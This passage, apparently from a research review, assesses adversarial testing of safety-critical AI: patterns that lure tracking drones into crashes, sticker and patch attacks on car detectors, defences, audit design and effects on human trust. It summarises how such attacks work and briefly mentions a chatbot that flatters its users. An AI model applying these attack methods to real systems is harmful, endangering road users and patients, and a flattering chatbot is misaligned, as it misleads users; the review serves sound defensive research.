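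The closest evidence for aircraft comes from small drones that follow a person. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas to make such a drone fly too close. The drone uses the size of the box its software draws around the person to keep its distance. The pattern makes the software draw a smaller box, so the drone flies closer, as if the person were moving away. As the drone approaches, its camera picks up finer detail in the pattern and the box shrinks further.

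When the attackers had full knowledge of the tracking model, their best patterns pulled the drone to within half a metre in every trial, although for safety an experimenter carried the drone along the ground. The team then flew three commercial drones ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within nine metres (close enough for a net gun) in 60% of flights and within six metres in 30%, but never crashed. The smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which start only about two metres from the person, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights respectively.

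Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones, which suggests that the pattern mattered and not just the umbrella. That pattern also transferred best between research models, but at a rate of only 18.2%. Laboratory tests therefore pointed to the right pattern for the drones but greatly underestimated its effect, whereas for the cars they overestimated the effect and pointed to the wrong attack. No fixed adjustment can convert a laboratory rate into a rate for a product, so an auditor has to test the product.

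A consumer drone also differs greatly from an airliner. It follows one person with one camera, and nobody has certified its software to aviation standards. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones lack the DJI Mini 4 Pro's checks on what it is tracking. If they are right, even a fairly inexpensive safeguard can stop a fooled model from causing a crash.

### Would anyone bother?

An attack can work on a product even if no criminal would choose it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start the field, made this criticism early in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. In a typical game, the attacker is given a picture and may only make changes too small for anyone to notice. Researchers rarely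 explained why a real attacker would accept that limit.

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a boxing match without permission and wants to avoid automatic copyright detection. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind obvious changes as long as they can still see the fight. Other attackers may use any input that doesn't look suspicious, or any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to give at least one convincing real example for whatever set of rules they study.

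The criticism that attackers have simpler options applies well to stop signs, which anyone can pull down or cover with a bag. It applies less well to a patterned jacket that hides a pedestrian from a car. A covered sign also misleads human drivers, whereas the jacket affects only the machine, and bystanders may see nothing wrong. Attacks on steering may also be hard to replace with something simpler. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites research in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could have reacted.

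In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that researchers should consider the cost of an attack. They obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Among the others, the pages that the researchers studied in detail used tricks that had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

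Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own working time. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues write in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model alone, although in practice it is one part of a larger system.

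The criticism has since become an argument against paying for robust models. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one that is less accurate by z. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, and every error costs the same, the robust model is worth having only if

A × p > z

For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. This ignores the extra cost of training the robust model and generously assumes that it is as accurate under attack as on normal inputs.

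By this rule, few safety-critical products would need a robust model. The most robust image classifier in Bunzel's review was about 6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best undefended model, so it would be the better choice only if at least about 6% of all pictures were attacks, and no car is attacked nearly that often. But the threshold is lower if attacks do more harm than ordinary errors, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as the average ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 6 in 100,000 pictures. An attacker who picks the moment when a pedestrian is crossing could well make the difference that large, since most ordinary errors on single pictures do no harm.

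Raff and colleagues are most persuasive on medical imaging. They argue that an intruder who can alter a scan unnoticed could more easily change the patient's record to show the same false diagnosis. Ransomware is also a more pressing problem for hospitals, because criminals can make money from it. The argument about records is weaker where a doctor checks the record against the scan, since the doctor might notice a forged report but would not notice a forged image. Still, a hospital with a limited budget should probably secure its network before it buys a robust model.

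The main reply is that attackers adapt, and research shows they can do so quickly. In 2017, one group of researchers found that stop signs altered with stickers didn't fool two standard object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO. About two months later, the group's *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) described attacks that fooled Faster R-CNN and carried over to a version of YOLO. Raff and colleagues accept this point, writing that if a company improves only its ordinary security, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest way in. They advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to take the risk seriously now.

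Adaptation by attackers matters more for a car than for a phishing filter. The filter's owner can retrain it soon after a new trick appears, but a car may stay on the road for 15 years, and by then attacks will be better than when it was approved. Testing a car against attacks that nobody uses yet is therefore reasonable, even if the same test would waste money on a phishing filter.

Artificial inputs can also reveal weaknesses that matter without an attacker. Ma and colleagues removed one feature at a time from generated stop signs and showed the results to a detector and to 100 people. People recognised only 19% of the signs without the word STOP, but the detector accepted 82% of them. The detector relied more on shape and colour. A manufacturer that learned this from an attack would have good reason to check whether red, roughly octagonal advertisements also make its cars brake.

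This reply doesn't justify every kind of test. A pattern of tiny pixel changes may never occur by chance, and training a model to resist it may not help with misleading advertisements. The critics are right that such tests get too much attention, which is a reason for auditors to keep testing but choose physical attacks that someone might plausibly want to carry out.

### Has anyone used one maliciously?

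Two searches by researchers found no documented case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial example against a vehicle, an aircraft, a medical device or infrastructure. In a February 2023 presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident of any kind that stemmed from adversarial examples. On whether real attackers compute gradients, their answer was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

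Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, taken mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. None involved a safety-critical system. Several were demonstrations by researchers, including a patterned sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition. In the clearest crime, attackers defrauded a Chinese government tax office of $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate real people and get past face recognition. No report suggests that they computed a perturbation.

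Neither search extends to the end of 2026, so a more recent incident could exist. Researchers carried out all the attacks on production cars described above. In another research demonstration, which Morgulis and colleagues mention, Tencent's Keen Security Lab triggered a Tesla's automatic wipers in 2019 by showing visual noise on a screen in front of the car.

The lack of cases is some evidence that the risk has been low so far. In many cars, sign recognition only puts a symbol on the dashboard, so an attacker gains little by fooling it. Attackers will have more to gain as cars act on more of what their cameras see. An attack could also go unrecognised. If a pattern on a sign caused a car to drive through a junction, the crash would look like an ordinary camera error unless the car had stored the pictures and an investigator examined the sign before somebody cleaned it.

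## Does adversarial testing make operators better prepared?

Adversarial testing can make operators better prepared, but only if they fix the failures it reveals and then test the fixes with attacks the developer hasn't seen. The evidence comes mostly from laboratories, simulators and a few short drives. No controlled study seems to show that products have fewer incidents after an adversarial audit.

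"Prepared" can mean almost anything, so an operator who wants to know whether testing helped should decide in advance what to measure:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Repairs before release | Weaknesses found, and how many stay closed when the auditor designs a new attack |
| Detection in operation | The share of failures that the system or its users notice, and the number of false alarms |
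| Safe fallback | The share of failures that end without harm |
| Response time | Seconds for a driver to take over; days for the company to send out a repair |
| Unseen attacks | The success rate of attacks that played no part in the audit or the repair |

### Retraining on adversarial examples

The most direct repair is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked pictures labelled with the right answers. The developer looks for the weights θ that solve

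minimise over θ: average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The part in square brackets is the problem of finding the most damaging change δ within the budget ε, which PGD is designed to solve. The minimisation around it is ordinary training. The method takes a lot of computation because the developer has to run an attack inside every training step. With ten attack steps, each training step takes about eleven forward and backward runs of the model instead of one.

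Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, avoided most of that extra computation by using each backward run twice, once to strengthen the attack and once to improve the model. They put patches on about half the objects in each training picture, kept only the parts of each patch that the model was most sensitive to, and added faint noise of up to 4/255 to the whole picture. They then tested the detector against patterned clothes, a kind of attack they had not used in training, and let the attacker optimise the pattern with full knowledge of the retrained model. The detector's score rose from 0.2 to about 60, on a scale from 0 to 100 that counts both missed people and false alarms. On ordinary photographs of people, the score fell only from 96.2 to 95.4.

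Training on patches alone gave a score of 1.6 against the clothes, and adding the faint noise raised it to 24.9. Nobody could apply that noise to a real street, so the result is some evidence that the artificial pixel attacks Gilmer and colleagues called toy games are useful, at least as training material.

An operator still can't assume that a published repair will work on its own model. When Li and colleagues used the same method on a transformer-based detector, it reached only 16.8 against the same kind of clothing. Most of their tests used computer-generated people, though the retrained model found the wearer in most frames of four real videos.

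A narrower repair can fail as soon as the attack changes. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, compared a detector retrained on patched stop signs with several other defences, including their own:

| Defence | Attack success, stop sign | Attack success, person | Score on ordinary pictures (0–100) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 68.5% | 56.2 | 1× |
| Retraining on stop-sign patches | 19.0% | 67.6% | 53.9 | 1× |
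| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 67.4% | 53.7 | 6.7× |
| Smoothing sharp detail (LGS) | 52.1% | 56.3% | 47.2 | 1.1× |
| Finding and erasing patches (SAC) | 72.8% | 63.5% | 55.8 | 5.6× |
| Masking parts of the picture in turn (ObjectSeeker) | 65.1% | 52.4% | 55.7 | 96.6× |
| AdROD, always on | 19.5% | 17.2% | 54.1 | 13.1× |

Retraining on stop signs worked well for stop signs but did almost nothing for people. A second, square patch worn by a person succeeded against the retrained detector 64.6% of the time, compared with 58.7% against the original. The retraining helped somewhat with cars, cutting one attack's success rate from 91.3% to 61.4%. This pattern would have been hard to guess without testing each kind of object. The attackers in the table optimised their patches against the undefended detector, so a patch optimised against the retrained one would probably succeed more than 19.0% of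 the time.

The retrained detector also missed about 12 more objects per thousand in ordinary pictures. This small loss affects every journey, but the retraining helps only if somebody attacks.

### Input checks and monitors

An input check tries to remove or recognise an attack before the picture reaches the model, but it may work only on certain kinds of attack. One such check, SAC, cut the success rate of the square patch on people from 58.7% to 12.4% but made no difference to the stop-sign patches. Its designers built it mainly for square patches with fine, busy texture, and the stop-sign patches had other shapes.

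These checks do even worse when the attacker knows about them. Li and colleagues tried ten defences that don't use adversarial training, most of them filters or patch detectors, and let the attacker adapt to each. None scored above 6 out of 100 against the patterned clothes. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) similarly reports that most of the networks an earlier study had trained to spot adversarial patches did poorly on kinds of patch they hadn't seen.

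In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Umeå University, Meyers (2025) measured the drawbacks of defences more broadly. One of its papers tested hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences on handwritten digits and tiny photographs. The defences were mostly filters on the model's input or output, such as adding noise or rounding the confidence scores. Every defence lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, and none helped against all the attacks. Another paper in the thesis found that adversarial retraining made computing time grow exponentially without reliably preventing confident mistakes. That result is for support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of model, and Li and colleagues' method suggests that retraining modern detectors needn't take so much computing time.

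The thesis also argues that accuracy on a set of attacked pictures, the usual measure of robustness, is a poor guide to safety. It doesn't account for how little an attack costs, and Meyers found that spending a few cents could break models that cost several dollars to train. He and his co-authors therefore compare how long a model takes to train with how long it survives under attack. If breaking the model is much quicker than training it, the developer can reject the design early. This is a sensible way to screen designs, although it doesn't show whether a broken model would hurt anyone.

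A second measure in the thesis, misclassifications per second of computing time, is less convincing. The tested networks made between about 0.1 and 100 errors per second under attack, while the strictest industrial safety level allows at most one dangerous failure in 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. But a wrong label isn't necessarily a dangerous failure, and a faster computer would score worse because it makes the same mistakes sooner. The comparison supports the thesis's conclusion that none of these defences makes a network safe enough to rely on alone, but it doesn't reliably show how far short they fall.

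In Wu and colleagues' own defence, a small network uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors for each picture, and the system combines their outputs. An attacker can study the method but can't know which detectors the car will use next. When the researchers optimised patches against this defence, the attack success rate on stop signs rose only from 19.5% to 25.7%.

Running ten detectors is slow, however. On the small computer the researchers used, the system handled 5.4 pictures a second, about half of what SMIRK requires. They made a second version that normally runs a single detector and tracks the objects it finds. If a tracked object vanishes for three pictures in a row, the other detectors switch on. This adds only 3% to the running time when nothing is wrong, and the system processes 13.9 pictures a second on average under attack.

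The second version is a good example of detecting a failure in operation, but it can detect the disappearance only of objects it has already detected. A pedestrian whose clothes hide them from the first picture onwards would not trigger it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest switching on all the detectors from time to time.

The defence's developers also tested it on recordings from someone else's vehicle, which few developers of defences do. In their own outdoor trial, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of pictures against the always-on version. On the other vehicle, whose wider camera made the sign look smaller, two patches succeeded in 31% and 22% of pictures, down from 76% and 72% without the defence. These percentages would fit samples of only about 30 pictures each, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, an operator who relied on the first trial would have expected far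 better protection than the defence gave on the other vehicle.

### Fallback and narrower operating conditions

An operator doesn't always have to repair the model. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three complete driving programs in a simulator. A patch on the road made all three stop the car. The paper reports steering results for two of the programs. In both, patches misled the model but failed to push the car out of its lane. In one, called TCP, the model aimed left, but a rule overrode it because this didn't match the GPS route. When the researchers switched the rule off, the same patch pushed the car out of its lane. The other program kept the car in its lane even without its rules, probably because of the controller that turns a planned path into steering.

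An auditor who tested only TCP's model would have recommended an expensive repair, while one who tested the whole program could have given the company the cheaper and more useful advice to keep the GPS rule. This advice matters because, as Wong and colleagues note, earlier research found that such rules can cause mistakes in normal driving, so an engineer might well remove the rule without knowing that it also stopped an attack.

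In a related approach that aviation engineers call run-time assurance, a monitor checks the AI component, and a simpler system takes over if the component behaves incorrectly. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses this approach along with plans for handling failures in flight, and concludes that aviation needs new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

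The monitor and the fallback both have to work, but researchers often develop only the monitor. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for attacks on self-driving software, but assumes that attackers don't know about it and leaves switching to a safe mode for future work. The safe mode needs its own adversarial test. If a car stops whenever it suspects an attack, anyone who can trigger the alarm can stop the car, perhaps in a tunnel or in front of an ambulance.

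Redundant sensors give the clearest benefit in simulation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, emergency braking prevented every accident once it had its own sensor. But the extra sensor must be able to act alone, and SMIRK's radar can't.

Another option is to restrict where or how fast the system may operate. Wu and colleagues simulated a car approaching a patched stop sign at different speeds. The undefended car's performance fell rapidly as its speed rose. With the on-demand defence, the car never missed the stop at speeds up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed it at 40 km/h, and did so more often when the computer could process only five to ten images a second. An operator could cap the speed at 35 km/h or require a faster computer. The cap costs nothing to install, but it makes the product less useful. These figures cover only one road scene and one type of patch.

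*Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study published on the UK government's AI assurance site, is the testing company Advai's account of its own commercial service. Advai attacks a system until it fails, then uses the failures to set limits on when the client should rely on the system. The company says this helps managers make better deployment decisions, but the case study doesn't name a client, give any figures or describe a decision that changed, so it doesn't show that the method works. Advai acknowledges that its tests can't cover every scenario and that clients need to repeat them as threats change.

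### Drivers, clinicians and drills

A test can also change what people do when the system fails, but drivers often have very little time to act. In the SMIRK example, the car had 2.8 seconds to start braking. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react, like the simulated one in Chen and colleagues' study, would have 0.3 seconds to spare, so a warning half a second late would not leave enough time.

Telling drivers to "stay alert" is a weak response to a failed test. A more useful response might be to tell them exactly which failures the system can't detect, so that they brake for a pedestrian without waiting to see whether the car will. Even then, real drivers are less dependable than simulated ones because they get bored, look at their phones and learn to rely on the car.

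Clinicians usually have more time. If an audit shows that someone on the hospital's network could alter scans before they reach the model, the hospital could ask radiologists who see a surprising result to compare the scan the model received with the copy stored on the scanner. Each comparison takes staff time, so the hospital would need to know how often this would happen before deciding whether the rule was practical.

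An incident drill would test the organisation as well as individual operators. The auditor could feed a known adversarial example into a test copy of the system without warning the staff on duty. The company would then record how long they took to notice the failure, identify which products used the same model, restrict the feature and release a fix. An attack success rate measures none of this. The argument for such drills is mostly common sense, and a good result for one company would not reveal much about another.

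### Does testing change decisions, or reduce incidents?

The most persuasive evidence would be a case where a company postponed or redesigned a product because of an adversarial test. Companies have little reason to publish such cases, since doing so would reveal a weakness and might help someone suing them later. The shortage of public examples therefore doesn't show that tests never change decisions, but it leaves outsiders relying on accounts like Advai's.

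Military programmes have published more about tools than about results. The Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (*GARD*) programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, worked on defences against adversarial attacks. DARPA (2021) described two of the tools GARD supported, a test bed called Armory for running repeatable attacks on defences and the software library of attacks and defences that Armory used. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that GARD's defensive tools had passed to the Pentagon's AI office. The handover suggests that the Pentagon found the tools useful, but it isn't evidence that any system in service fails less often.

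A newer programme, SABER, is meant to fill part of that gap by building a team that attacks military AI under realistic conditions. DARPA writes that researchers usually test attacks in far more controlled settings than a battlefield, and that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". In a DARPA article, SABER's manager adds that nobody has a well-developed way to assess the battlefield AI already in use.

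A controlled study of incidents would be very difficult. Suppose untested cars had two serious incidents per million car-years of a kind that adversarial testing could prevent, and that testing halved this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 24 million car-years of data from tested cars and as many from untested ones. The real rate is probably much lower, since two searches found no documented malicious attack on a safety-critical system. Companies that pay for thorough audits may also be more careful in other ways, which would make their products safer even if the audits had no effect.

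For now, the evidence has to come from the more immediate but indirect measures in the table at the start of this section. A detector retrained to resist more adversarial patches is better prepared for that kind of attack, but it may never encounter one in use, and the retraining may have made it worse at detecting people in the rain.

### How an audit could leave an operator worse off

Critics can go further and argue that adversarial testing may leave an operator less prepared than no testing at all.

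Companies will train their systems to pass the specific tests auditors use. If an auditor always uses patched stop signs, a company can retrain its detector on those alone, as Wu and colleagues did. The detector will then score much better in the audit, but pedestrians will be as easy to hide from it as before.

Passing an audit may encourage a company to take more risks. To save money, a carmaker with a certified detector may drop the second sensor, speed limit and driver training that it would have reason to keep if it knew the detector was weak. The certificate may also be wrong, since expert reviewers can miss a serious weakness. A leading security conference accepted a paper on a defence called AI-Guardian, and *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) later presented an attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. The attack could change each pixel by a large amount,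 up to 0.25, but the attack paper describes the defence as obviously insecure because its evaluation had departed from a published checklist.

Testing also takes time from other safety work. A month of work on patterned jackets leaves engineers less time for rain, low sun and children stepping out from behind parked cars, all of which cause accidents. If retraining the detector also makes it miss a few more people on ordinary roads, it could cause deaths without having saved anyone, since no malicious attack has been documented.

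Finally, the audit goes out of date quickly. The company may retrain the detector the following month, change the camera or remove a rule like TCP's. Each change can reopen a weakness while the company still holds its certificate.

### Keeping the audit useful

These objections are strong against an audit that runs a few published attacks once on one model, but weaker against an audit designed with the objections in mind.

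The best protection against training to the test is for the auditor to keep at least one kind of attack secret from the developer, use it before and after the repair, and report how much the repair reduced its success. In Wu and colleagues' results, retraining reduced the success of the stop-sign attack by 74% and that of the first attack on people by about 1%. A difference that large would clearly show that the repair was specific to stop signs. The auditor needs the success rates from before the repair as well as after it, because one attack may have been weaker from the start.

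Held-out attacks can also expose smaller gaps. *ARMOR++* (2026) tested a deepfake detector after adversarial training. A standard attack similar to those used in training succeeded 6.1% of the time, while a newer one that combines several methods succeeded 19.8%. Neither attack was tailored to the defence, so even the higher figure may understate the detector's weakness. Once the developer has seen a held-out attack, the auditor needs a different one for the next audit, which adds to the cost.

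A company can retest a model after an update without repeating the whole audit. Meyers suggests running a short set of attacks automatically after every software change, as programmers already do with ordinary tests. In his experiments, attacks that used only 100 pictures and ten steps broke many models within seconds. A short test can catch an update that makes the model much easier to attack, but it will miss weaknesses that take a stronger attack to find. The company would still need a full audit after a major change, such as a new camera or a different type of network. The audit report should also list the rules and sensors the result depended on, so an engineer who wants to remove one knows to ask for a new test.

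Testing the whole system helps answer the objection about money. The auditor can first inject errors directly, as Chen and colleagues did, to find out which failures would cause a crash, and ask the company to repair only those. The company can then choose repairs that are also useful when there is no attacker. An independent brake sensor works whether the camera missed a pedestrian because of a patterned jacket, mud or low sun, while retraining the detector on patterned jackets may help only with the jackets.

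## Does adversarial testing cause unwarranted distrust?

Adversarial testing could make people distrust a system that deserves their trust, because people often trust an AI less after watching it fail. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the relevant experiments showed people mistakes, altered road signs, certificates or warning labels, but not the results of an adversarial audit. Some of these experiments also suggest that people expect too much of AI to begin with, in which case a bad test result may bring their trust closer to what the system deserves.

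### When distrust is unwarranted

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) use John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated if it matches the system's actual reliability. People who trust a system too much rely on it when they shouldn't. Unwarranted distrust means trusting a system less than its reliability justifies, and it leads people to turn down useful help.

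In their 2021 paper *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Alon Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If someone trusts a good emergency brake because of a friendly voice in an advertisement, that trust is unwarranted, because they would trust a bad brake just as much. The paper also treats trust as specific to a particular thing the system is supposed to do, so a driver can rightly trust a brake in ordinary traffic and rightly doubt that it would withstand an attack.

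Suppose an audit finds that a car's automatic emergency braking fails to detect pedestrians in a certain patterned jacket, and a driver who always watches the road switches the system off as a result. Pedestrians in the jacket are no safer, because the system wouldn't have braked for them anyway, and every other pedestrian has lost a safeguard. Switching the system off would make more sense if the audit had found an easy way to make the car brake for obstacles that aren't there, since the car wouldn't have that danger without the system.

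Different audiences make different decisions, so distrust costs them different things:

| Audience | What they decide | What too little trust can cost |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether to accept the technology on their roads and in their hospitals | Opposition to a system that would save lives |
| Users, such as drivers and clinicians | Whether to follow the system, check it or switch it off | Correct warnings and advice that nobody follows |
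| Operators | Whether to buy, repair or withdraw the system | Money spent on the wrong repair, or an older and worse product kept in use |
| Regulators | Whether to approve, restrict or recall the system | Delay to a safer product |

Nearly all the experiments below recruited members of the public online and asked some of them to imagine being users. These experiments are weak evidence about engineers, hospital buyers and regulators, the people most likely to read a full audit report.

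### How people react when they see an AI fail

The best-known reason for concern is a 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers paid for accurate forecasts, so avoiding the algorithm could cost people money.

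Adversarial tests produce mistakes efficiently, and many of those mistakes look stupid. For example, a model may misread a stop sign with a few stickers on it, when a person can see at once what it is. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, found some evidence that mistakes on easy tasks reduce people's trust the most.

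In one study, 225 people identified birds in photographs with help from an AI that was 96% accurate on unaltered pictures. Each person made a guess, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. The researchers used PGD to attack five of the first 16 pictures. For some people they chose the five at random, and for others they chose birds that people usually find easy to identify. Everyone then saw ten more unaltered pictures, and the AI got all ten right.

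People who had seen attacks on easy birds agreed with the AI less often on those ten pictures than people who had seen attacks on random birds (p = 0.031). They also reported slightly less trust, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The choice of which pictures to attack explained only about 2% of the variation in agreement.

The experiment can't show how much the attacks reduced trust overall, because every group saw attacks. It's also debatable whether the distrust was unwarranted. If all five attacks worked, people had just watched the AI get nearly a third of its answers wrong, and they couldn't know that the next ten would be fine. Their caution led some of them to reject correct answers, but it was reasonable given what they had seen.

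Lu and colleagues then designed a program that estimates how much a person trusts an AI and times its attacks to reduce that trust with as little effort as possible. Such an attacker wants people to abandon a good system, so individual wrong answers matter to the attacker only because people see them. Few threat models include this goal, but it would be worth considering for a diagnostic tool that doctors can stop using.

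*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence that trust doesn't always match reliability. In the study, 364 participants worked with a simulated AI that sorted 14 pictures, either for a military security check or for social media moderation. The AI made either no false alarms or one, which was severe or mild and came on the first picture, the last or one in between.

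Trust in an AI that got 13 of 14 pictures right depended on when the mistake came, even though the timing made no difference to its accuracy. Trust averaged 2.72 out of 5 when a severe mistake came last and 3.35 when a mild one did. In the military setting, a severe mistake at the end left trust 0.85 points lower than no mistake. A mild mistake at the end did not lower trust there, and that group's average was slightly higher than those of the groups that saw no mistakes. None of the follow-up comparisons in the social media setting was significant.

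One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." That is a sensible reason to trust the system less, and it would have been just as sensible if the mistake had come first.

Freel and colleagues divided people into 16 groups of only about 23 each. When they left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They also tested only false alarms, but people worry most that an emergency brake will miss a pedestrian.

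Still, the result suggests that auditors should be careful about the order in which they present their findings. A board that watches a simulated car run someone over at the end of a briefing may trust the system less than if it had seen the same video at the start. Companies could also benefit from the effect. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could manipulate trust by arranging a system's outputs so that the best come last.

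### Do people expect too much to begin with?

Lowering people's trust in AI could be an improvement if they already overestimate how well it withstands attacks. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* that people do overestimate this. They recruited 230 people online and analysed answers from 166, excluding 64 who had no driving licence, failed an attention check or seemed to be using software to fill in the survey.

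The survey used 22 pictures of 11 types of American road sign. Each picture appeared in four versions: the original, one with hard-to-see changes made by PGD, one with visible changes that imitated a physical attack, and one with its pixels scrambled. People rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they could recognise the sign, and that "current AI technology" could. The average rating across both questions was about 6.2 for the originals and for both kinds of attacked picture, but 2.5 for the scrambled ones. People rated the AI only slightly below themselves.

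Garcia and colleagues conclude that people overestimate AI, but they assume that the attacked pictures would fool it every time and didn't test them on a real car. That assumption comes from research on particular models. Most sticker attacks failed on the commercial cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, so a high rating may be about right for some cars.

The PGD pictures are especially weak evidence. They look almost the same as the originals, and nobody told the participants about the changes, so participants had little reason to rate the two differently. The pictures with visible changes are more informative, since participants could see that something was wrong and still expected the AI to handle them.

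Expecting an AI to read a defaced sign is also different from trusting it to drive. The same people's trust in AI for autonomous driving averaged 4.49 out of 7, slightly above the neutral midpoint. An audit that taught them about sticker attacks could correct their views about signs without showing that their general trust was too high.

In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) surveyed 100 American car owners, who gave lower ratings to an attacked stop sign and an attacked road surface than to normal ones. They also expected the attacks to affect an AI's driving more than a human's. Their average ratings of the AI on attacked pictures were still above the midpoint of the scale, which the researchers interpret as a lack of awareness, but it could equally mean that many people weren't sure.

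Each person then watched one of two 11-second videos of a simulated self-driving car. Forty-three people saw a patch on the road make the car swerve into an oncoming truck. The other 57 saw the car overshoot an altered stop sign without hitting anything. Everyone rated the same six statements about AI at the start and end of the survey.

The paper reports two results about trust, and it's easy to confuse them because its wording is loose. Judging by the order of the questionnaire, they belong to different statements:

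| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| "I can trust AI in autonomous driving" | People who saw the crash agreed less than people who saw the stop sign, and the gap was wider after the videos (p < 0.001) |
| I would trust AI more if I knew more about how it perceives the road | Agreement fell over the course of the survey (p = 0.035) |

The second result seems to show only that people became less confident that learning about the AI would increase their trust, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as a reduction in trust. The first result is better evidence that a video of a failure lowers trust.

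Even the first result doesn't show that learning about attacks lowers trust, because the two videos differed in both the type of attack and the outcome. The crash is the more likely cause of the lower trust. Of the 57 people who saw the stop-sign video, 54 wrote that the car had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned anything wrong with the sign. Several people who saw the crash blamed ice. Most participants therefore watched an adversarial attack without realising it, so an auditor who shows a video also has to explain what caused the failure.

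### Do reports and certificates have the same effect?

Most people will never watch an adversarial test and are more likely to learn about one from a certificate, a percentage or a few examples in the news.

The experiment closest to a real test report is in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto, 2022). The researchers told 289 people that a program for classifying film reviews was 89% accurate, then showed each person four examples of its work. Some people saw four correct answers, some saw two correct and two wrong, and some saw four wrong. The more wrong answers people saw, the less they trusted the program and the less willing they were to recommend it, although the stated accuracy was always the same.

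If a program is 89% accurate, four of its outputs picked at random would all be wrong only about once in 7,000 times. The examples in an adversarial report are at least as unrepresentative as four such errors, because the auditor searched for failures. Readers may well give a striking picture of a failure more weight than the accuracy figure printed beside it.

People can also learn about real faults from examples. In a second experiment, Bracamonte and colleagues asked people to choose between two programs, one 87% accurate and the other 89%. Fewer people chose the more accurate program if its explanations repeatedly showed it treating the word "recommend" as a sign of a bad review. The people who avoided it for that reason had noticed a fault that the accuracy figure didn't show, so at least some of their distrust was warranted.

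Written warnings seem to have a much weaker effect than visible failures. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tends to flatter its users, with 2,610 participants who discussed a real personal dilemma with it. Labels that disclosed the flaw lowered several measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. A chatbot is very different from a car, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a plainly worded audit finding would cause panic. It also suggests that a warning alone might not make drivers more careful.

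In Tausch and colleagues' experiment, investment outcomes affected trust far more than assurances about the AI did. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000 through an adviser. Some read that the adviser was an AI certified by TÜV, the German testing organisation, and others that it was an AI mathematically proven to work correctly. Neither assurance significantly changed trust compared with an AI without one. The researchers then told people that the investment had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations lower after a loss than after a gain, even though the researchers attributed the loss partly to the market.

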